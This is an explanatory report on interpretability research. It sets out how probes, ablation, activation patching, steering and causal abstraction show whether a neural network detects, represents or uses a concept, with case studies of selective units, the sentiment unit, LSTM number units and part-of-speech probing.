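# Detecting, Representing and Using a Concept: What Interpretability Evidence Shows

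## The three claims and the evidence for each

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn from their training data and how they compute an output from an input. Researchers in this field often write sentences like "the model represents sentiment". A researcher who writes this has usually given film reviews to a language model (a network trained to predict text), examined the numbers it computes while producing its output, and found that some of them correlate with whether a review is favourable.

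The sentence can then mean any of three things. It may mean only that some part of the network is more active on favourable reviews than on hostile ones. It may mean that the network holds sentiment as a variable, separate from things that usually come with it, such as the word "great". Or it may mean that the network's output depends on that variable, so that changing the variable would change the text that follows.

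Researchers have long worried about confusing these three claims. Between 2016 and 2019, they catalogued many kinds of information that they could extract from networks. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still call for caution about what to conclude from the presence of such information.

### Units, activations and directions

A neural network is a sequence of layers, and each layer is a list of units. A unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight set during training, adds up the results, and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the unit's activation on that input. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. A layer's activations, listed in order, form a vector. The last hidden layer of BERT, a language model that Google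 released in 2018, has 768 units in its base version, so each word or symbol it processes becomes a point in a 768-dimensional space.

A direction is a vector in that space. Multiplying an activation vector h by a direction v entry by entry and adding up the products measures how far h lies along v. A single unit is the special case where v has a 1 in one entry and zeros elsewhere. Researchers at first studied mostly single units, but many units respond to several unrelated things, so the focus has moved to directions and to sparse autoencoders, which are large learned dictionaries of directions. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) lists all of these among the things that researchers call a "feature".

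In this report, a unit, direction or feature *detects* a concept when its activity correlates with the concept on the inputs tested. A network *represents* a concept, or encodes it as a variable, when part of its internal state tracks the concept's value, including on inputs that separate the concept from its usual correlates. The network *uses* the concept when changing that part of the state changes its later computation in the way a change in the concept would predict. A confound is a correlate of the concept that could explain a result instead.

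These are working definitions, chosen because experiments can check them. Many people would reject the definition of "represents", since it is disputed whether representing a concept already implies using it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, separate the two, as the definitions above do. Joshi and colleagues hold that we must know a model uses a concept before we can say the model encodes it. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, find both usages, and some in between, across neuroscience, computer science and philosophy, and decline to endorse any one of them.

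### A network with two hidden units

A small example shows how one of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose a network receives two numbers for each photograph. The first, a, is 1 if the photograph contains a dog and 0 if it doesn't. The second, b, is 1 if the photograph was taken outdoors and 0 if it wasn't. People tend to photograph dogs outdoors, so a and b are equal for 90% of images. Hidden unit h1 copies a, hidden unit h2 copies b, and the output equals h2. The table tracks 1,000 images through this network. Removing a unit means setting its activation to zero.

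| Image | Number | h1 | h2 | Output | Output without h1 | Output without h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, outdoors | 450 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog, indoors | 50 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No dog, outdoors | 50 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| No dog, indoors | 450 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a researcher compares h2 with the label "dog", the two match on 900 of 1,000 images, where guessing would give 500, so h2 detects "dog". But h2 holds the variable "outdoors", and it does not match the "dog" label on any of the 100 images where a and b disagree. The label matches h1 on all 1,000 images, so the network does represent "dog". Removing h1 changes no outputs, so nothing downstream depends on it, whereas removing h2 changes 500 outputs.

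Removing a unit in this last step shows whether the network relies on it, but not what information it carries. Suppose the researcher thinks of the network as a dog detector and scores its output against the dog labels. The score is 90%. Removing h1 leaves it at 90%, and removing h2 lowers it to 50%. The researcher could easily conclude that the network relies on h2, which is correct, and that h2 is the dog unit, which these scores don't establish. Only the 100 disagreeing images can show what h2 carries.

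Real training produces similar situations. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), image classifiers learned from pictures in which two properties, such as shape and colour, each predicted the label perfectly. One property was always much easier to extract from the trained network than the other, though nobody could have predicted which from the labels alone. In one classifier, AlexNet, colour was almost perfectly recoverable, while shape was harder to recover from some layers than it had been before training.

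### Four kinds of evidence

The easiest evidence to collect comes from running the network on many inputs and recording a unit's activations. The researcher can compare average activations with and without the concept, or sort the inputs by activation and read the top ones. Both methods support the claim that the unit detects the concept, but only on the inputs tested, and the most common mistake is forgetting this limit. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) sorted 164,246 questions from the website Quora by the activation of unit 221 in BERT's last layer. The top questions asked about the meaning of songs. When they used Wikipedia sentences, the top examples opened with a date and reported an event. When they used sentences from novels, the top examples described people pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of things.

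This unit was typical. Annotators looked at ten-sentence lists for 25 units, and both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the lists, compared with 14% for sentences drawn at random. Across four collections of text, a unit showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average. Annotators also saw patterns in 82% of the lists for random directions, so a clear pattern in the top sentences isn't even good evidence that the researcher has found a privileged direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of this to the geometry of activation space. In their account, each collection occupies its own region and neighbouring sentences resemble one another, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction will have something in common.

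Probing is more systematic. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations without changing the network. The standard probe is linear, ŷ = Wh + b, where h is the activation vector, ŷ is the predicted label, and training sets W and b. If the probe beats a stated baseline on examples it was not trained on, the concept is decodable. Linearity matters because a powerful enough probe could do computation that the network hasn't done. Baker and colleagues point out that a sufficiently complicated decoder could recover the identity of objects from the retina. A later stage of the network could plausibly extract whatever a linear probe can, so linear decodability is a proxy for a format that the network could use.

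A successful probe supports "detects". It can also support "represents" if the test examples separate the concept from its usual correlates. It cannot support "uses", since a probe for "dog" on h1 would score 100%. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a probe that predicts sentiment from a model's twelfth layer with 92% accuracy. In their view, this result justifies saying that sentiment is linearly decodable from layer 12, but not that "the model represents sentiment at layer 12".

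Confounds are the most common problem with probes. Bau Lab's *Tutorial* on the method gives the example of a probe for mentions of France, trained on examples that mostly mention Paris as well. The probe may learn to detect "Paris" instead. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, created a real case with a classifier of skin lesions. They pasted the outline of a microscope lens into pictures of melanoma that they used to examine the network, but not into its training data, so the network could not have learned to rely on the lens. Yet as they raised the correlation between lens and melanoma in the examination pictures from 0.30 to 0.94, with the network unchanged, the importance that a linear probe assigned to the lens in the late layers also rose, to as much as 12% of the total shared among 18 concepts. A method that accounted for all the concepts together kept the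 lens below 1%. The same problem arises in the toy network, where a probe for "dog" on h2 scores 90% on the images above but would score 50% on a set where half the dogs and half the other pictures were outdoors.

To find out whether a network uses a concept, researchers have to intervene. The simplest intervention is ablation, the removal of a unit, direction or feature, for example by setting it to zero. If the output changes, the network depended on that part in some way, but the part may still matter if nothing changes, because other parts can compensate. Hu and colleagues cite work in which later components of a language model partly made up for the loss of an attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text). The same thing happens in the toy network if we add a third hidden unit, h3, that also copies b, and set the output to 1 whenever h2 or h3 is 1.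 The output then depends only on h2 and h3, yet removing either one alone changes nothing.

Activation patching can detect what ablation misses here. The researcher runs the network on a source input and a target input, copies some of the activations from the source run into the target run, and lets the computation continue. In the modified network, copying either h2 or h3 from the run on an outdoor photograph into the run on an indoor one flips the output from 0 to 1. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves more generally that in some cases every individual patch flips the decision and no individual ablation does. A part can therefore be sufficient to change the output without being necessary for it.

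What patching shows about a part's content depends on which source and target are paired. If the source shows a dog outdoors and the target shows an empty living room, copying h2 from the source to the target flips the output, which fits "dog" and "outdoors" equally well. If the source shows an empty beach and the target shows a dog on a sofa, copying h2 flips the output from 0 to 1. Only "outdoors" fits this result, because the source has no dog.

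A subtler weakness of patching is that the patched state may be one that no natural input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds this across a wide range of intervention methods. Such states are often harmless, but sometimes they activate a pathway that the network never normally uses, and that pathway produces the expected answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on ordinary test prompts, so the researchers could tell exactly which interventions depended on them. They then trained a method that searches for the best direction to swap on a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she". When the planted pathways were of a kind visible in single units, 81–100% of the method's successes ran mainly through them.

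It is less clear how often this happens in unmodified networks. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on units outside their normal range. In the larger Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on a subject–verb agreement task did, but only when Liu and Chen excluded the directions most likely to carry the real signal from the search. Their check detects unusual values in single units but can miss unusual combinations of normal values, so the low figures are reassuring only about single units.

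Steering adds a vector to the network's state h instead of replacing part of it. The researcher picks a direction v, usually the average activation on examples of a concept minus the average on counterexamples, and runs the network with h + αv, where α sets the strength. If the output moves towards the concept, the researcher has what Joshi and colleagues call a control handle. This is evidence that the direction affects the output, but only weak evidence that it is the network's own variable for the concept.

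The toy network shows why. The average of (h1, h2) is (1, 0.9) on images with dogs and (0, 0.1) on images without dogs, so the steering direction for "dog" is (1, 0.8). Adding this direction to the activations on an empty living room raises the output from 0 to 0.8. All of the increase comes from the "outdoors" part, though it can look as if the researcher has found the dog direction that the network uses. Because the output doesn't depend on h1, the direction (−1, 0.8), which reverses the dog part, raises the output by the same amount.

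Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make the same argument for large models. Under a linear approximation, adding to v any vector that doesn't affect later layers leaves the output unchanged, so infinitely many directions have the same effect. They also extracted sentiment directions from a Llama model by two different methods. The cosine between the two was −0.54 (1 means the same direction, −1 the opposite), but the sentiment of the resulting texts differed negligibly. The sentiment would also have differed little if neither direction had much effect, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the algebra.

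Causal abstraction is the most demanding kind of evidence. The researcher writes a simple algorithm, proposes which part of the network corresponds to each variable, and checks that interventions on the network have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the algorithm. The usual test is to swap the proposed variable between two runs. A good match supports both "represents" and "uses" for that algorithm and that assignment of parts. A fairly good match needs careful interpretation, because a different variable may match better. For example, if the algorithm is "output whether there is a dog" and its variable is assigned to h2, swaps between random pairs of images give the predicted result 90% of the time. If the variable is "outdoors" instead, they give the predicted result every time.

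The method fails when the assignment of parts is too flexible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, arbitrarily complicated maps between activations and variables can match any network to any algorithm. They then reached a 100% match with language models that had random weights and had learned nothing, on a task of working out which of two people receives an object. Most work avoids this problem by allowing only linear maps, but its conclusions then depend on the assumption that networks store their variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that no pretrained large language model was then known to store a causal variable non-linearly, although a small network trained to repeat sequences did so. The assumption seems reasonable for large models but remains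 unproven.

### Why the claims do not form a ladder

Showing that a part of a network affects the output does not show that the part represents the concept a researcher has named. In the toy network, the output depends entirely on h2, which correlates with "dog" but represents a different variable, "outdoors". The network does represent "dog" in h1, but doesn't use it. So the three claims can't be ranked from "detects" to "represents" to "uses" with evidence for a higher claim automatically covering the lower ones. The kinds of evidence can be ranked, however. Joshi and colleagues use an ordering from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which runs from association to intervention to counterfactuals about a single run, and each step needs stronger evidence than the one before.

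*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) formalizes two of these gaps. It counts a variable as encoded if the internal state carries any information about it, which is a much weaker condition than "represents" above. It proves that a variable can be encoded without being decodable to a given accuracy. For example, the unit h2 carries 0.53 of the 1 bit needed to determine whether there is a dog, and no rule based on h2 alone can get its error below 10%. It also proves that a variable can be decodable even when changing it does not affect the output, as with h1.

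Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both situations in one trained network. They trained a vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid. This kind of network cuts an image into patches and keeps an activation vector for each patch, plus one summary vector for the whole image. In the last layers, a linear probe could recover the total count with over 90% accuracy from the vector of a patch containing a shape, but patching that vector did not change the network's answer. Huang and Chang suggest that by then the network no longer moves information from the patches to the summary vector.

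The middle layers showed the opposite pattern. Huang and Chang took the vector for one shape from an image with two shapes and copied it to the position of the same shape in an image with only one. The network's answer changed from 1 to 2, yet probes recovered the total count only poorly from these vectors. The count could still be present in a format that a linear probe misses. But when Huang and Chang repeated the experiment with three and four shapes, the copied vectors often moved the answer towards the source image's count without reaching it. That would make sense if the vectors held not the count itself but some ingredient of it that the network's answer depends on.

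## Units that respond to one class or sentiment, and what happens when they are removed

Many early claims about what a neural network represents concerned single units. A researcher would find a unit far more active on one kind of input than on others, such as pictures of dogs or favourable reviews, and name the unit after that input. In 2018, a group at the AI company DeepMind pointed out that the well-known studies of such units had not checked whether the network depended on them. The simplest check is to remove the units, and the results of doing so led researchers to disagree about what removal can show.

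### The class selectivity index

The DeepMind group, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, scored units in image classifiers with an index that they adapted from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class it responds to most strongly, and μ_rest is its average activation on all other classes. Suppose a classifier sorts pictures into ten classes, and one unit averages 6 on ships and 2 on everything else. Its class selectivity is (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. A unit that responds equally to all classes scores 0, and a unit that responds only to ships scores 1.

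The index measures how lopsided a unit's responses are, not how much information they carry about the class. Suppose another unit outputs 6 on every picture from five of the classes and 0 on every picture from the other five. Its output separates the two groups perfectly, but its selectivity is only about 0.38 because four of the other nine classes excite it as much as the top one. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged this weakness and repeated their experiments with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reveals about the class. They found similar results.

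### Removing selective units from image classifiers

Morcos and colleagues studied three networks: a small one that reads handwritten digits, an 11-layer one that sorts small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes, and a 50-layer one that sorts ImageNet images into 1,000 classes. The two larger networks are convolutional, so each of their units is a filter that slides across the whole image. The researchers set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much worse the network did on new images.

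Removing more selective units did not generally do more damage. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095, where 1 would mean that the two orderings agree perfectly. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. The early layers produced nearly all of that negative correlation, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues concluded that trying to understand networks through their most selective units might be misleading, and that such units might even harm performance.

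Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. One of their networks sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, and one of its units responds to beds. Removing this unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on bedrooms by 15 points and on youth hostels by 23. With 365 equally common classes, losing all accuracy on one class would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.27 points.

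Zhou and colleagues then recorded the largest drop in accuracy that removing each unit caused in any one class. In the last convolutional layer, removing more than half of the units, one at a time, caused a drop of over 10 points in at least one class. Some of this must be chance, since the largest of 365 noisy numbers, one per class, will usually be well above zero. However, removing random directions in the same layer produced smaller maximum drops, so chance can't explain all of it. Removing more selective units tended to cause larger maximum drops but still had little effect on overall accuracy, as Morcos and colleagues had found.

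When a unit is removed, the class harmed most isn't always the one the unit prefers. Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the most harmed class from a unit's selectivity for every class. It was right for only 38% of the units in networks it had not seen, though guessing among 365 classes would do far worse. These experiments are therefore stronger evidence that individual units matter to particular classes than that each unit matters to the class a researcher would name it after.

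Both groups removed units from trained networks. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, asked instead whether a network needs to develop selective units at all. They trained networks to minimize the usual classification error minus α times the units' average selectivity, so a positive α rewards selectivity and a negative α penalizes it.

In a network trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, a moderate penalty on selectivity cut average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. A stronger penalty cut selectivity to 0.12 and left accuracy about where it started. In a CIFAR-10 network, Leavitt and Morcos could reduce selectivity by a factor of about 20 while losing roughly two percentage points of accuracy. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested.

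A network trained with this penalty could make every unit look unselective while some weighted combination of units still responded to one class. To test for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations they could find. These also became less selective as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where the penalty made little difference to them.

This design shows that networks can classify images well without strongly selective units, but not that an ordinary network makes no use of its selective units, because the penalty produces a different network. The general conclusion that selective units are unnecessary is also too strong, because their importance depends on the layer and the stage of training. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, found that selectivity rises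 sharply during the first few passes through the training data and then falls in all but the last group of layers. Penalizing it from the start made the network significantly less accurate, whereas penalizing it from the fifth pass onwards made little difference. Throughout training, removing selective units from the last group of layers did more harm than removing random ones.

### Why removing one unit can mislead

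Leavitt and Morcos avoided ablation partly because of redundancy, as in the toy network's two copies of "outdoors". Dropout, an ordinary training method, can encourage such copies. It switches off a random fraction of units at each training step, so a network does better if it doesn't depend on any single unit. Morcos and colleagues trained digit networks with dropout and found that they could later remove about the same fraction of units as dropout had switched off, with minimal loss of accuracy on the training images. When Zhou and colleagues added dropout to a convolutional layer, removing any single unit in that layer did much less damage.

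One remedy is to remove several units. Zhou and colleagues removed units one after another, each time choosing the one that most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units reduced accuracy on the class by 28 points on average, and removing ten reduced it by more than 40, while removing random units had a negligible effect. Another option is to remove a direction, which removes the information along that direction from every unit that carries it. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) recommends this after finding that removing a readable unit that distinguishes function words from content words barely changed a language model's predictions.

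A large effect from removing a unit can also mislead, because zero may be an abnormal value for that unit. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) warns that setting units to zero can do harm unrelated to their importance. It suggests that this could explain a reported "language network" inside language models, if the researchers who reported it had selected units with extreme activations. Replacing a unit's activation with its average can do even more damage than setting it to zero, as it did in Morcos and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks.

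### The sentiment unit

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) described the best-known single unit in a language model in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a network to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network was a type of LSTM, which reads text one step at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next. One of the 4,096 units in its memory took clearly different values after positive and negative film reviews.

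A simple threshold on the sentiment unit classified IMDB film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, and a classifier that used all 4,096 units reached 92.88%. The gap measures only what the other 4,095 units add once the sentiment unit is available. Radford and colleagues took the small gap to suggest that this one unit held almost all the model's sentiment information, but the other units could hold much of the same information and still add little accuracy.

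Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested what the other units contain. Using four sets of reviews, they trained classifiers on the full memory, on the memory without the sentiment unit, and on the sentiment unit alone.

| Reviews | All units | Sentiment unit removed | Sentiment unit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences (SST) | 91.76% | 91.87% | 88.52% |
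| Short film reviews (MR) | 87.52% | 86.96% | 84.52% |
| Customer reviews (CR) | 91.38% | 90.72% | 88.33% |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 92.28% | 91.77% | 91.46% |

Removing the sentiment unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 points, and on one dataset accuracy rose slightly. On the film review sentences, a classifier trained on 100 random units usually beat the sentiment unit alone. So the network's memory also held a lot of sentiment information in other units.

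Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from the inputs to a separate classifier and then retrained that classifier. They did not remove it from the language model, so their result concerns whether sentiment can be decoded without the unit and does not show whether the network uses it. In a position paper, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos nevertheless presented the result as a finding about the network. They wrote that ablating the unit had minimal impact on "the network's ability to detect and label sentiment", whereas Donnelly and Roegiest had written about a classifier's ability.

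Radford and colleagues intervened on the language model itself by holding the unit at 1 or −1 at every step while the model wrote reviews. The sample reviews were positive when the unit was held at 1. At −1, all of them contained negative sentences, but some also contained positive ones, such as "Great little item." Radford and colleagues suggested that this might be because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. The experiment is good evidence that the unit influences what the model writes, but a count of how often the sentiment changed and a comparison with other units held at extreme values would make the evidence stronger.

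It is also unclear whether the unit tracks a review's overall verdict. Radford and colleagues described it as a running estimate of local sentiment. When Donnelly and Roegiest added "Wonderful" to the end of every film review sentence, the accuracy of the classifier trained on all the units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%, close to guessing. Adding the word once hardly affected accuracy on full-length reviews, but adding it ten times lowered accuracy to 50.30%. The test used the whole memory at the end of the text, so it doesn't isolate the sentiment unit, but it suggests that recent emotional words could account for much of the unit's apparent ability to track sentiment.

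### The number units

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) chose a task that makes this kind of confusion easier to rule out. In "the boy near the cars greets the guy", the verb must agree with "boy", even though "cars" is closer. They tested whether an LSTM trained on Wikipedia gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, then removed its units one at a time.

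Removing either of two units had an unusually large effect. Without unit 988, accuracy on sentences with a singular subject and a plural noun between the subject and verb fell from 87.2% to 54.2%, where guessing gives 50%. Without unit 776, accuracy on sentences with a plural subject and a singular noun in between, such as "the boys near the car greet", fell from 92.0% to 48.0%. Accuracy stayed higher in some hard cases, such as 63.7% without unit 776 when an adverb came before the verb. Removing unit 988 did substantial damage only when the subject was singular, and removing unit 776 only when it was plural, which general damage to the network would not explain.

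Lakretz and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the subject's number from the network's activity at the subject, then applied it to the activity at each later word, using only sentences whose two nouns differed in number. They scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and values near 0 mean reversed answers. For units 776 and 988, the score stayed high up to the verb. For the rest of the network, it dropped to about 0 around the second noun. The other units tracked the number of the latest noun, which usually matches the subject's number but doesn't in these sentences.

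The wiring explains how the two units keep their information. An LSTM unit updates its memory by the rule

C_t = f_t × C_{t−1} + i_t × C̃_t

where C_t is the memory after word t, C̃_t is the new information, and the "gates" f_t and i_t are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much old information stays and how much new information enters. In unit 988, i_t is high at a singular subject and low afterwards, while f_t stays high until the verb. The stored value therefore survives the second noun. A further unit, 1150, is active between subject and verb and has unusually strong connections that push the gates of both number units into this holding state. The number units' connections to singular verbs also differ clearly from their connections to plural verbs.

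The same network also has redundant units. On easy sentences like "the boy greets the guy", removing any single unit did no noticeable harm. Lakretz and colleagues then removed ten short-range units that track the latest noun, all at once. Accuracy on the easy sentences fell significantly more than when they removed random groups of ten. Testing only single units on easy sentences would therefore have missed the network's number units.

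### Removing groups of units in newer models

More recent studies usually remove groups of selective units and check whether the damage is specific. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle did this in vision models trained without labels (*Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, 2024). Removing units selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words produced a different pattern of recognition errors in each case. According to the Kempner Institute's summary, removing the face units made the model worse at recognizing dog breeds, among other things. This fits Zhou and colleagues' point that removing a unit can impair recognition of classes not named in its label. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) reports that suppressing face-selective units impaired face recognition, and that activating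 them biased the model towards perceiving faces whatever the input.

In language models, how much the choice of units matters depends on how many are removed. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) removed the 0.5% of units most responsive to grammatical agreement, which lowered performance on a grammar test by 5.34%, compared with 0.97% for random units. Removing 5% of units lowered performance by 15.17%, compared with 12.72% for random units, so most of the damage no longer depended on which units were chosen. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) found much more specific effects across six models and 46 tasks. Removing units that mattered for one language task lowered performance on other language tasks by 20.4%, but on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. That study chose units by their estimated causal effect, whereas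 class selectivity is based only on when a unit is active.

Choosing components by their activity remains unreliable. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) selected attention heads whose patterns looked relevant to a task and then removed them. Some heads causally contributed to the model's performance, but others only correlated with it, had no effect, or interfered with the task.

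Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, question labels such as "face-selective". Following a standard definition, they counted a unit as face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to each of several other categories. A unit can pass this test by responding only to faces, or by responding to all the categories and slightly more to faces. Across 35 trained vision models, they identified very different units when they used different sets of test pictures. The face units also separated human from animal faces much more sharply than the corresponding region of the human brain does, and the body units were highly sensitive to visible limbs.

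Dipani and Ratan Murty also predicted human brain activity from the models with the selective units left out, and the predictions were about as good as before. As in Donnelly and Roegiest's experiment, the remaining units carry enough information for an outside predictor, but the models may still need the selective units for their own tasks.

### Which claim each unit earned

| Unit | Detects | Represents | Uses |
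|---|---|---|---|
| Bed unit | Beds | Not tested | Supported: recognition of bedrooms and youth hostels suffers |
| Sentiment unit | Sentiment of reviews | Doubtful: may track recent emotional words | Supported by sample texts, without counts |
| Units 776 and 988 | Number of the subject | Supported, including when the nearest noun differs | Supported for long-distance agreement |
| Ten short-range units | Number of the subject, until another noun appears | Number of the latest noun | Supported for the group, on easy sentences |

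No test of the bed unit separates beds from the other things that bedrooms and youth hostels have in common. The sentiment unit still needs to be measured on its own, with reviews whose verdict conflicts with their last few words. Lakretz and colleagues used sentences with a similar conflict to test grammatical number, so their two units have the strongest case for all three claims. But they only set the units to zero. A more direct test of whether the network uses unit 988 as the subject's number would be to give the unit the value it takes after a plural subject and check whether the model then prefers a plural verb.

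## Grammatical properties that probes can read out of a model

Lakretz and colleagues found their number units by testing units one at a time. A more common way to look for grammar is to train a probe on a whole layer, and the standard test case is part of speech: whether a word is a noun, a verb, an adverb and so on. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, ran this experiment on ELMo, a language model that reads each sentence in both directions and produces a vector for every word at every layer. The steps were:

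1. Take 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text in which every word carries one of 45 tags, such as "plural noun".
2. Run ELMo on the sentences and record its first-layer vector h for each word.
3. Train a linear probe to predict each word's tag from h.
4. Test the probe on new sentences.

The probe chose the right tag for 97.2% of words. Two problems make it hard to conclude from this that ELMo encodes part of speech.

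### Control tasks

Most English words nearly always have the same part-of-speech tag. If a probe can tell from a vector which word it belongs to, it can learn the task itself by memorizing a list ("the" is a determiner, "dog" is a noun) and score well without any grammatical information from ELMo.

Hewitt and Liang used a control task to measure how easily a probe can memorize tags. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn with roughly the frequencies of the real tags, and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. ELMo can't have learned anything about these tags, so a probe can only predict them by memorizing. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. This measure is unrelated to the class selectivity of units.

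| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes perform about equally well on the real tags. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units does almost as well on nonsense tags, so we can learn little about ELMo from its 97.3% accuracy on the real ones.

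The control task also complicates comparisons between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may be more accurate on the first layer only because that layer makes words easier to identify. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, tested this by also giving the probe ELMo's context-free vector for each word, so that they measured only what each layer added. The first layer still had the advantage, but it shrank from 0.04 to 0.02 bits.

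A control task rules out memorized word lists but not confounds. For example, a layer that recorded only spelling patterns, such as the "-ly" at the end of many adverbs, would also make real tags easier to learn than random ones. Barez and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property.

### Why the amount of information is the wrong measure

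The second difficulty comes from information theory. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proposed that a probe should estimate mutual information, written I(T; R), which is how much knowing the vectors R reduces uncertainty about the tag T. A theorem called the data-processing inequality states that processing data can't add information. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence S alone, so

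I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)).

If BERT never gives two sentences the same vectors, someone could in principle work backwards from the vectors to the sentence. The inequality then holds in the other direction too, so BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about part of speech as the raw text does. The same would be true of a network with random weights if it also gave every sentence different vectors.

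Pimentel and colleagues concluded that there is no difference between a representation that encodes the tags and a probe that learns them, so researchers should use the most accurate probe available. Their own measurements suggest this doesn't settle the matter, because real probes measure how easy the information is to extract. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. In theory, BERT's vectors can't contain less information than fastText's. The English estimates agreed. Of 3.61 bits of uncertainty about the tag, 0.23 remained with BERT and 0.39 with fastText. But in six of the eleven languages, less uncertainty remained with fastText. In Turkish, 0.36 bits remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. Pimentel and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of training probes on limited data, and they called for a rigorous definition of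 ease of extraction.

Hewitt and colleagues count only the information that a chosen family of probes, such as all linear ones, can extract from a model's vectors. They point out that an encrypted document carries the same information about its topic as the plain version, but a reader without the key can use only the plain version. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) counts the bits needed to transmit the labels together with the probe that predicts them, so a more complicated probe adds more bits. By either definition, a network can make information more accessible by processing it. "BERT encodes part of speech" then means that a certain kind of probe could extract part of speech from BERT's vectors.

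### Properties that the task does not need

A probe may find information that is irrelevant to what the network does. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, studied networks that decide whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, about 70,000 in total, so tense could not help with the decision. They trained others on the same number of ordinary pairs.

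Probes for tense did about equally well on models trained on past-tense pairs and models trained on ordinary pairs. With one network design, accuracy was 82.8% for the past-tense model and 82.9% for the ordinary one, compared with 50% for guessing. Results were similarly close for probes that detected whether the subject or object was singular or plural.

Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell to about 63%, again with little difference between the two kinds of training. The rules that selected the past-tense pairs agreed with the standard tense labels only 89% of the time. A second experiment avoided this problem. Networks had to decide whether two strings of the letters a and b started with the same letter, and Ravichander and colleagues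 inserted a c at a random place in half of the strings. The c was noise, but a probe could still detect it far more often than chance. The probe did worse on smaller networks, which suggests that networks with spare capacity retain information that their task doesn't require.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed removing the information that a probe finds and measuring how the model's predictions change. They applied the following procedure to BERT:

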